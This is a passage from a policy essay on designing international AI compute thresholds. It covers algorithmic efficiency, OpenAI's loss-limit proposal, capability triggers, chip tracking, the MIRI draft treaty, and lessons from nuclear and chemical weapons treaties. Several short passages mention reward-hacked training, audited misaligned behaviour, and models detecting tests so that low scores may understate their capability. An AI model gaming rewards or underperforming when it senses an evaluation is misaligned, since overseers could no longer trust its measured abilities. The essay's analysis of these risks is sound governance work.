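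Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that American rules for large developers start at 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. A treaty could hardly exempt smaller developers by revenue, and a threshold of 10^25 would also bind France and Saudi Arabia.

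### Catching the wrong developer

Suppose that an American developer is seven months ahead of a foreign rival in algorithms alone, and that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. The American methods are then about 2.8 times as efficient (6^(7/12)). If the rival needs 10^26 operations to train a model with a certain capability, the American developer needs about 3.5 × 10^25. A threshold at 5 × 10^25 covers the rival's model but not the American one, although the two are equally capable.

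The rate of progress makes a large difference:

| Efficiency gain per year | American advantage after seven months | American developer's compute | Above a threshold of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Both developers |
| 6-fold | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Only the rival |
| 60-fold | 10.9 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Only the rival |

Seven months probably overstates the American lead in algorithms. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, but this gap is in overall capability, and American developers have also had more compute. If algorithms account for only half of the gap, the American advantage at sixfold progress shrinks to a factor of 1.7. The American developer then needs about 5.9 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold applies to both developers.

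Published methods shorten the lead further, because a rival can use them as soon as it understands them. Distillation also lets the rival gain some of the benefit of the American computation without repeating it. If distillation halved the operations the rival needed, its run would use exactly 5 × 10^25. A regulator that counted only the rival's own operations would also underestimate the computation that had contributed to the model.

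The example fits China poorly, because Chinese developers have often used less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, was trained with 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. Kimi came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only about two points lower. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations would have had the reverse effect of the one in the example, covering the American model but not the Chinese one.

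Some of that saving in compute comes from arriving later. In the example, a rival that waits seven months will have methods as good as today's American ones and will also need only 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore wrongly catches mainly developers that want to match the frontier at once and use more chips to make up for weaker methods. A Chinese company short of chips can hardly do that, but a newcomer in the Gulf could if it had a huge cluster and few experienced researchers. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have caught the model from Saudi Arabia's Aramco but not Kimi K2 Thinking.

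### Why the threshold has to fall

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that algorithmic progress also creates pressure to lower the threshold. Barnett argues that a compute cap works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and if all models below the cap are safe. Better algorithms gradually undermine both conditions.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it drops a hundredfold in about four years. At sixfold a year the same drop would take about two and a half years, and at 60-fold a little over one. After that drop, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24, which a national research programme or a well-funded start-up could afford. A follower state might come under the rule without training anything larger than before, because researchers elsewhere had found better methods.

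How far the threshold must fall depends partly on defences. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest investors' models and then spread. Overseeing those investors would therefore address the most severe risks for a time, which the leaders could use to prepare. A company with a stronger model might find and repair software flaws before anyone exploited them with a weaker one. If that worked, governments could let the weaker models spread without lowering the threshold. Defence may be harder in biology, because a better model does little to protect people from a pathogen designed with an older one. For dangers of that kind, a rule that covered only the leaders would stop protecting people once many others could do the same harm.

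Barnett would restrict research, as the MIRI draft does, to slow the fall in the compute needed to train a dangerous model. He thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI progress for more than a few months, and that progress already made is almost impossible to undo. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would no longer be feasible.

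According to backslashN, Kaplan's disclosure is "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to matter. Nesov is less alarmed. He estimates that the methods discovered in 2026 cut the compute needed to train a model like Fable 5 about threefold, to 10^26 operations, which still requires a very large cluster. A cap at 10^26 would therefore do almost nothing to stop models at that level, while a cap at 10^25 could still stop them without affecting ordinary university projects. Negotiators would have to expect to lower even the 10^25 cap later, and to tell the follower states so before those states signed.

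### Computation after pre-training and in use

Much recent progress has come after pre-training, above all from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published measurements show little improvement in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

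A threshold that counts every stage of training, as European and Californian law do, includes reinforcement learning, but it may still miss much of what makes a state a leader. Kaplan stresses that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers use huge amounts of it for experiments and for producing artificial training data as well as for reinforcement learning. A company might run thousands of experiments to find a better method, then use that method in one modest training run. The state with the most chips could therefore lead because its companies can run more experiments, even if the size of their final training runs doesn't reflect that lead.

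The compute used to run a model raises a similar problem. A reasoning model often does better when it works longer on a question, and Barnett warns that this might make a model dangerous even though its training stayed below the threshold. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run one copy. A follower state that obtained the weights of a capable model could therefore improve its performance by using more compute on each answer, without a new training run. But if a dangerous improvement took a great deal of compute, it might only be possible on large clusters that inspectors were already watching.

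Total computing capacity therefore identifies the leading states better than the size of a single training run does. The United States has about 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022, and a secret improvement in training methods does not change that share. A threshold for computing clusters would use this information, but it would also wrongly catch countries that only host other people's chips.

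### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Another option is to measure the model instead of the computation used to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure based on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that follows. Perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, expresses the same thing as a number of equally likely choices. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

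Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the upper end of Pachocki's range in two or three months.

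A loss limit would solve the problem in the worked example. It would treat two developers who reached the same loss alike, however many operations each had needed, so the leader's secret methods would give it no advantage under the rule.

Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The most damaging is that it misses reinforcement learning entirely. Anthropic has its own version of the capabilities index, and 机器之心 gives its scores for four OpenAI models alongside their loss:

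| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was much more capable.

The next objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low loss. Developers might, for example, change the settings near the end of pre-training and recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to notice subtler ones they would have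 to read the training code and examine the data.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pre-training would push developers to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by undesirable means. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour was rarer in models with stronger pre-training, with the score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of these models to recognise that it was being tested.

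Losses also aren't directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test. They are more concerned that companies would keep improving their algorithms while the limit prevented them from using the results. Someone could steal those improvements, or a company could break the limit and catch up very quickly. Even so, they support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning.

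### Capability triggers

A capability trigger would impose duties on any model that scored high enough on agreed tests. It would track the leaders better than a compute threshold does. A trigger set at 149 on Epoch's index in August 2025 would have covered GPT-5 but not Grok 4, whereas a 10^26 compute threshold would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5. Several of the best Chinese models that autumn scored about 145. If the usual gap held, the trigger would have applied to China some months after the United States, once Chinese models became as capable.

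A fixed score on capability tests would not keep the burden on the leading states forever, because the access effect brings more developers up to that score each year. Negotiators could instead set the threshold a fixed distance below the score of the world's best model. Like a rising compute threshold, this would spare most follower states but leave some dangerous models unexamined. Capability tests would at least prevent a leader from escaping the rules by using better methods.

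The greater difficulty is verifying capability. An inspector can estimate training compute without seeing the model, but to measure capability, an evaluator has to know that the model exists and use it with the best tools available. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 and its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so tests of released models alone would have missed the company's strongest model. Outside evaluators could test such models if companies let them in, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do. The United States seems much less likely to admit Chinese evaluators to a military laboratory, or China to admit American ones.

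Developers might also hold a model back during a test. Kaplan thinks they would have less reason to do so than if the measure were loss, because a company that makes its product worse loses customers and one that lies risks being caught. This is a fair point about companies, but a government laboratory has no customers to lose. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a low score may not mean that a model is weak, even if its developer is honest.

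Capability tests also can't enforce a cap on their own, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if the model became too capable, much as Scholefield and colleagues propose in their conditional treaty. But the inspectors would still need a compute figure to know which runs to visit.

The most workable arrangement is probably a fairly low compute trigger, such as 10^25, followed by capability tests that determine the remaining duties. An efficient American model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 would no longer be exempt. The developer of a Saudi model that used a lot of compute without becoming very capable would have to report it and have it tested, but would then be free of the heavier duties. The Saudi government would have good reason to ask who was running the tests, because most people qualified to run them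 now work in the countries whose companies Saudi developers would be trying to catch up with.

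## Whether a threshold can be enforced without limiting other states' access

Inspectors can test only the models they know about, so a state that wanted to evade a threshold would train its model at a secret site. With enough smuggled chips, that site could be almost anywhere. If a treaty can prevent this without limiting what follower states buy or rent, the burden of a threshold can stay with the leading states. If it can't, the complaint about access applies to the threshold itself as well as to American export policy.

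### How enforcement works

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, someone has to control it. That gives the enforcers three tasks:

1. Watch declared facilities, so that nobody uses the chips there for a forbidden run.
2. Stop new chips from reaching undeclared facilities.
3. Find the undeclared facilities that already exist.

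Inspectors can monitor declared facilities well by installing cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they are still unsure, they can have the chips switched off. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, these measures would mostly affect the United States and China, plus a few countries that host very large data centres.

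The other two tasks can involve any country. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, refuse transfers to buyers outside the regime, and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. They think this is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. But refusing transfers to buyers outside the regime would limit some follower states' access to chips.

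Many proposals don't go that far. Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight of them, four of which are treaty proposals and four of which are papers on verification:

| Task | Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch declared facilities | On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Watch declared facilities | Inspections of suspected sites at short notice | 6 |
| Stop chips reaching undeclared facilities | Registry of chip locations | 7 |
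| Stop chips reaching undeclared facilities | Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Stop chips reaching undeclared facilities | Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Stop chips reaching undeclared facilities | Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Stop chips reaching undeclared facilities | Limits on cloud access for non-parties | 1 |
| Find hidden facilities | Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Find hidden facilities | Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |

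Nearly all of the eight would record where chips are, but only three would control exports of AI chips. The papers on verification don't set out complete agreements, so who may buy chips is less relevant to them, and the table is weak evidence that a threshold can do without access controls. The four treaty proposals are evenly split. The MIRI draft, with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, with a cap of 10^25, both include export controls on chips. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which both set their caps at 10^27, do not. Four proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but a lower cap does need more control over sales, because the clusters that could break it are harder to find.

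### Why small clusters are hard to find

A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

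At 40 per cent utilisation, each cluster in this table would take about nine and a half months to reach the threshold beside it:

| Threshold | H100s needed | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | Cooling towers on a fairly small building |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | Cooling units like a hospital's |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning |

A state that tries to hide a cluster can make it harder to find, for example by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would remain untraced, enough for 10,000 clusters of 100 chips each.

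Controlling chip sales makes hidden chips much easier to police. If no new chips reach unmonitored buyers, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty begins, and any they miss will be outdated within a few years. If anyone can buy chips and take them anywhere, inspectors have to keep searching indefinitely. This is the best argument for access controls, and it doesn't depend on wanting to hold other countries back.

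Treaty designers worry even about countries that have never trained a large model. Barnett points out that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, however small their share of the world total. If a few governments refused tracking, other states could probably manage them by applying pressure, but tracking might become infeasible if those governments had enough chips.

The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Better detection would reduce the need to control sales. But Koopmanschap and Barten examine only what is technically possible, and governments may object to inspections that fall well short of that.

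### What the MIRI draft gives members and non-parties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI details what enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP could involve. An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It could act only by consensus, so either country could block any decision. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinated inspections, and Council members would pay the regular budget.

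Each member state would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was if inspectors could monitor it. A university with 24 chips might have to send them to someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within the country. The Council might be able to disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how they were being used.

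| | United States and China | Other members | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden | Risk of sanctions or force |
| Buying AI chips | Normally allowed | Normally allowed | Normally refused |
| Buying chipmaking equipment | Only if both agree | Only if the United States and China agree | Normally refused |
| Renting chips in member states | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring |
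| Changing the treaty | Only if both agree | May make recommendations | No role |
| Inspecting a suspected site | May request or veto | May request | No role |

The treaty text in the MIRI draft does not restrict cloud access for non-parties, although Koopmanschap and Barten count the draft as the one proposal that does. Scher and colleagues mention a ban in their commentary, as a further step members could take if they had to.

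A state that never signed could still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if it trained above the draft's limits without authorisation, because the draft treats all such training as aimed at superintelligence. Non-parties would also need the technical body's authorisation to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

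Members would do better, but they would have no right to chips. Under the presumption of approval, the technical body would normally allow a sale, but no one would be obliged to sell. The United States could sign the treaty and still refuse licences under its own export rules, which now extend to Malaysia and Brazil. Scher and colleagues say states would have a positive incentive to join because members could own and make chips without provoking a hostile response. A country that can already buy chips freely would mostly gain protection from a threat that the treaty itself would create.

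The leading states would accept the same limits on chips as everyone else. An American factory would need China's consent to buy a Dutch lithography machine, which is a bigger concession than anything the draft would require of Kenya. But Kenya would have far less control. The United States and China could each veto an inspection of a suspected site on their own territory, but the draft gives Kenya no such veto. The technical body would share everything it learned with the United States and China, but not with Kenya. The Kenyan government would largely have to trust that neither power had a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues would also allow less intrusive inspections of sensitive military sites, and they admit that this might look unfair.

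The argument for the small Council is that neither leading state would join otherwise and that fewer members can react faster. This is a reasonable case for giving the United States and China a veto over inspections of each other, but a weaker one for letting only those two states decide whether South Korea may buy chipmaking equipment.

### Who may buy chips, and on what terms

Exporters could sell chips only within a fixed group of states, sell them to any state that accepts monitoring, or sell them to everyone and track where they go.

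A fixed club of states is the hardest arrangement to defend because a state outside it can't earn access by behaving well. Rules that depend on where a company has its headquarters work in much the same way. If the club consisted of American allies, the United States could buy chips and China could not, whatever either did about safety. The members would have accepted no comparable limit on themselves.

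Belfield would instead make access depend on how a state regulates frontier AI. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would check each state's regulation against agreed standards, and only states that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. A state that failed could qualify later. Belfield expects the threat of being denied chips to work because new generations arrive too quickly for anyone to stay at the frontier by stockpiling old ones. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, making it far narrower than the MIRI draft's restrictions on non-parties.

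In principle, this condition could bind the United States as well. American companies import most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, and the exporters could refuse to supply a country that didn't meet the condition. The United States might well not meet it now, since it has no federal law with a compute threshold. But Taiwan relies on American protection and is very unlikely to cut off American data centres. The condition would be much easier to enforce against Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, and Belfield expects them to resent it.

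A certification scheme can also cover more than chips. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Trager and colleagues in which an organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country could then lose access to foreign models because its own regulator was too weak, even if nobody there intended to train a large model. For this to be fair, certified states would at least have to help poorer ones pay for a regulator.

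Tracking chips without limiting who may buy them would burden follower states least. Buyers, including American companies, would register their chips and admit inspectors to any cluster above the threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the world's major powers began tracking all AI chips.

The leading states could even apply limits to themselves first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff at AI laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It suggests that the United States could slow its own development first and offer China a reciprocal audit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also sees merit in starting with domestic regulation and then trying to extend it abroad. Neither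 step would require limits on what Malaysia could buy.

If a buyer stops cooperating, a registry still shows where a chip was when someone last reported it, but it doesn't prevent the owner from moving the chip or turning inspectors away. Better chips could help. Belfield describes a location check that sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which would arrive slightly too late if the chip had been moved from Europe to China. More drastically, chips could need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop such mechanisms well enough to resist a capable state.

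A certificate of this kind would be an access control built into the chip. If the US government issued the certificates and only exported chips needed them, a Brazilian hospital would own machines that a foreign government could switch off. This would be more equal if chips in the United States needed certificates too, and if several states had to approve them. A milder option is to slow the connections between chips, so that the chips can still run models but are hard to combine for a large training run. Belfield suggests that exporters could sell these chips to countries that are not allowed to buy ordinary ones.

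If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, tracking chips without limiting purchases might be enough. A state that cheated would need 10,000 chips for more than nine months, probably in a building that satellites could find. A determined state might still hide it, but the offence would only be failing to report and test a model. A threshold at that level can therefore burden mainly the leading states.

Inspectors couldn't enforce a cap at 10^24 FLOP without controlling who receives chips. Anyone with 100 unmonitored chips could break the cap within a year, and its supporters believe that a single violation might eventually be catastrophic. The follower states are therefore right to see access controls as one of the cap's burdens. A treaty that began with a higher threshold and let everyone buy chips might have to impose conditions on purchases after a few years, as better algorithms made a lower threshold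 necessary.

### What the leading states could offer

If follower states must accept monitoring to buy chips, they can reasonably ask for something in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of a report from the research organisation GovAI, describes three possibilities: sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. GovAI's report lists technological self-determination among the reasons for sharing benefits, but a subscription to an American model would do little to provide it.

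Guaranteed computing services would come closer to preserving other states' access. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a way to attract members, but no article of their draft guarantees it. The cost would be modest by industry standards. Giving each of 100 countries the use of 1,000 H100s would cost the leading states about $2.6 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour, not much more than the computing for one training run of 10^27 FLOP.

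The leading states could easily break this promise of access if the chips were in their own data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards, under which a state could lose access to shared pools of computing power for serious or repeated violations. That is a sensible penalty for cheating, but whoever runs the pool could also cut off access to pressure a country in an unrelated dispute. Follower states would be safer with the chips on their own territory, provided that nobody could disable them remotely without a good reason.

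Several states could also build a facility together. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies to train frontier models, at a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner country's place in the queue for aircraft depended partly on how much it paid. Canada might gain a good deal from such a partnership, but Kenya would gain little. The allies would have some power to insist on their share, because the project would need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories.

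The MIRI commentary suggests that the United States and China could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if either power left the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest this to discourage withdrawal, but it would also give the host countries more power. A host that controlled the site could insist on using some of the chips, so it wouldn't have to rely only on promises of access. The arrangement would require extraordinary trust from two governments that regard AI as vital to their security.

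Money is easier to offer. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led France's preparations for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing in developing countries. The €500 million would pay for the computing for about two training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so it could support many smaller projects but not a national competitor to OpenAI. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) mention the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits, and warn that rivalry between the United States and China influences who benefits from AI. A fund that depended on yearly donations would be exposed to that rivalry, since either power could favour friendly countries.

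Under the MIRI draft, follower states wouldn't have to pay for the treaty's central body, but they would have to set up a domestic agency to police research and update their register of chips every 90 days. The draft has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helps developing countries pay for compliance with limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Giving other states seats and votes would require the leading states to give up control instead of money. The MIRI draft allows the Council to admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect these to be states with considerable power or some particular leverage over AI. That could describe the Netherlands or Japan, but not Haiti. Each new member would also gain a veto, which would slow the Council down when better algorithms might require a quick decision.

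Negotiators could avoid most of that delay by giving follower states a narrower vote. In an emergency, the draft already lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, a lower threshold could require approval from both the Council and a majority of follower states. But the vote would offer little protection unless negotiators also changed the draft's amendment rule, which would let the United States and China remove the vote by agreeing between themselves.

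An expiry date has the advantage of taking effect without anyone having to act. The MIRI draft treaty would instead last indefinitely. All members would attend a conference every three years, but they could not change the treaty there. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, and a fixed end date would encourage states to prepare to race as soon as it passed.

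Letting only the trade restrictions expire would be less dangerous. After ten years of clean inspections, for example, a member might no longer need the Council's consent to buy chipmaking equipment. The country could still build a chip industry and then leave the treaty. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring any departing state to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable, but a state determined to leave might refuse.

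The leading states' most substantial offer would be to reduce their own stock of chips. The MIRI draft doesn't require this, although it lets the Council limit how many AI chips factories produce each year. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly. If owners only replaced the chips they had, the United States would keep its current share of the world's computing capacity, and follower states would find it harder to increase theirs.

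At 2025 prices, destroying a million H100s would cost roughly $31 billion. The draft already has a procedure for destroying chips, and inspectors could confirm that it was done, but the effect would fade as the owners bought newer chips. Reserving part of each year's production for follower states would have a more lasting effect. Inspectors already tracking every chip from the factory could check that the reserved ones arrived. But the United States would give up some of its lead, which Amodei wants to use to gain time for safety.

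## What earlier treaties with unequal burdens show

Governments have often signed treaties that burden some states more than others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal in its wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same wording for everyone, but it cost two powerful states far more than the rest. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time and covered many of their costs.

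### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country, but only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then. A compute threshold fitted to existing models could single out states in the same way.

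The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material and inspects facilities. West Germany and Japan complained during the negotiations that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian facilities to inspection. All five nuclear-weapon states now have voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but they choose which facilities to offer and can leave out military ones. The treaty's inspections therefore fall mainly on the weaker states, whereas inspections under a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall mainly on the leading ones.

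In return, the treaty promises the other members access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It gave a state without nuclear weapons 180 days to start negotiating its safeguards agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force, but it sets no date for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, but mostly because the Cold War ended, and none of the five has given up its weapons.

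India refused to join, objecting that the treaty accepted the arsenals of five states without a deadline for giving them up. One of the five was China, which had defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India could join only by giving up the weapons it has built since, because changing the cut-off date would require the consent of all five states.

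Defenders reply that the date recorded which states already had the bomb and gave nobody a permanent right to it. A declassified American paper on the draft treaty, in the National Security Archive's collection, gives the spread of weapons to more countries as the reason for acting. Most countries would have been less safe if every state had been free to build the bomb, and the five nuclear states would not have signed a treaty that disarmed them at once. This is a good reason for Mexico to join, since its Latin American neighbours make the same promise, but a much weaker one for India, whose most powerful neighbour was allowed to keep its weapons.

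Nearly every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Most of them had never tried to build a bomb, and several that could have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. These states gave up an option they had little wish or need to use. Most follower states would be in a similar position under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though fewer would be at 10^24.

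### Nuclear export controls

The treaty also bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies this provision. Under the treaty, safeguards must not hamper economic development.

Suppliers soon added restrictions beyond those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Since 1992 its members have generally required any buyer that the treaty doesn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Developing countries complained that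 a group they had not chosen was limiting the access to peaceful nuclear technology that the treaty had promised them.

This supports the follower states' fear that controls will tighten after they have signed. But the suppliers tightened controls mainly because of a test by a country outside the treaty, not because of the treaty itself. Without the treaty, suppliers worried about the bomb might have refused more sales.

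In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group undermined its own case for requiring full safeguards by exempting India. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India. India could now import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, whereas Brazil and South Africa had accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities to get the same access. A compute treaty would be open to the same abuse if the United States could excuse a friendly state from the conditions for buying chips.

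### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest match to a compute threshold. It forbids every member to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and it gave members that had them ten years to destroy them. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, and the OPCW, which carries out the Convention, confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these stocks had been destroyed.

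Russia had 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022) reports that the United States had by then destroyed 26,606 tonnes, or 95.81 per cent, of its most dangerous category of weapons, which implies a total of about 27,770 tonnes. Together the two countries accounted for about 94 per cent of the tonnage declared by the eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that had stockpiles. The other 185 members had none to destroy.

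The United States spent more than $41.7 billion destroying its chemical weapons between 1986 and 2022, roughly $1.5 million per tonne. Much of the money went on safety, because people living near the depots objected to burning nerve agents and Congress had the army look for other methods. Russia paid for part of its programme with American aid.

The Convention's burden fell on the states that held the dangerous stocks, and the argument for a compute threshold is likewise that the burden should fall on the states that have the dangerous technology. The Convention allowed no state to keep its existing stocks. In this respect it was stricter with the leading states than the MIRI draft treaty, which would let owners of large AI models keep using them.

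However, the two powers gave up weapons they hardly wanted. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock more than a decade before the Convention took effect. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the weapons had never been used in battle and had become obsolete. Washington and Moscow had also already made agreements with each other in 1989 and 1990, which, according to SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone*, helped shape how the Convention's members declare and destroy their weapons. An American government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" would find a cap on training much harder to accept.

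The Chemical Weapons Convention was enforced leniently against powerful states. The United States missed the 2007 deadline for destroying its stockpile, then missed the final deadline the treaty allowed, in 2012, and finished in 2023. Other members approved the first extension and tolerated the later delay, though Russia and Iran used it to question American commitment. This leniency did little harm because the weapons sat in guarded depots, but a state that ignored a cap on AI training for even one year could train several new models.

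The OPCW could also verify only what states had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It admitted that it had chemical weapons and destroyed them well before its deadline, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. The Convention's equal wording probably helped, since India had long said that it would accept a ban that applied to everyone. But chemical weapons were worth much less to India than nuclear ones, so comparing its choices can't show how much the wording mattered.

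### Thresholds and inspections in the chemical industry

The Convention also has triggers for ordinary industry. It lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that the first schedule, which includes nerve agents, is the most tightly controlled. The third consists of chemicals that factories often make in large quantities for civilian use.

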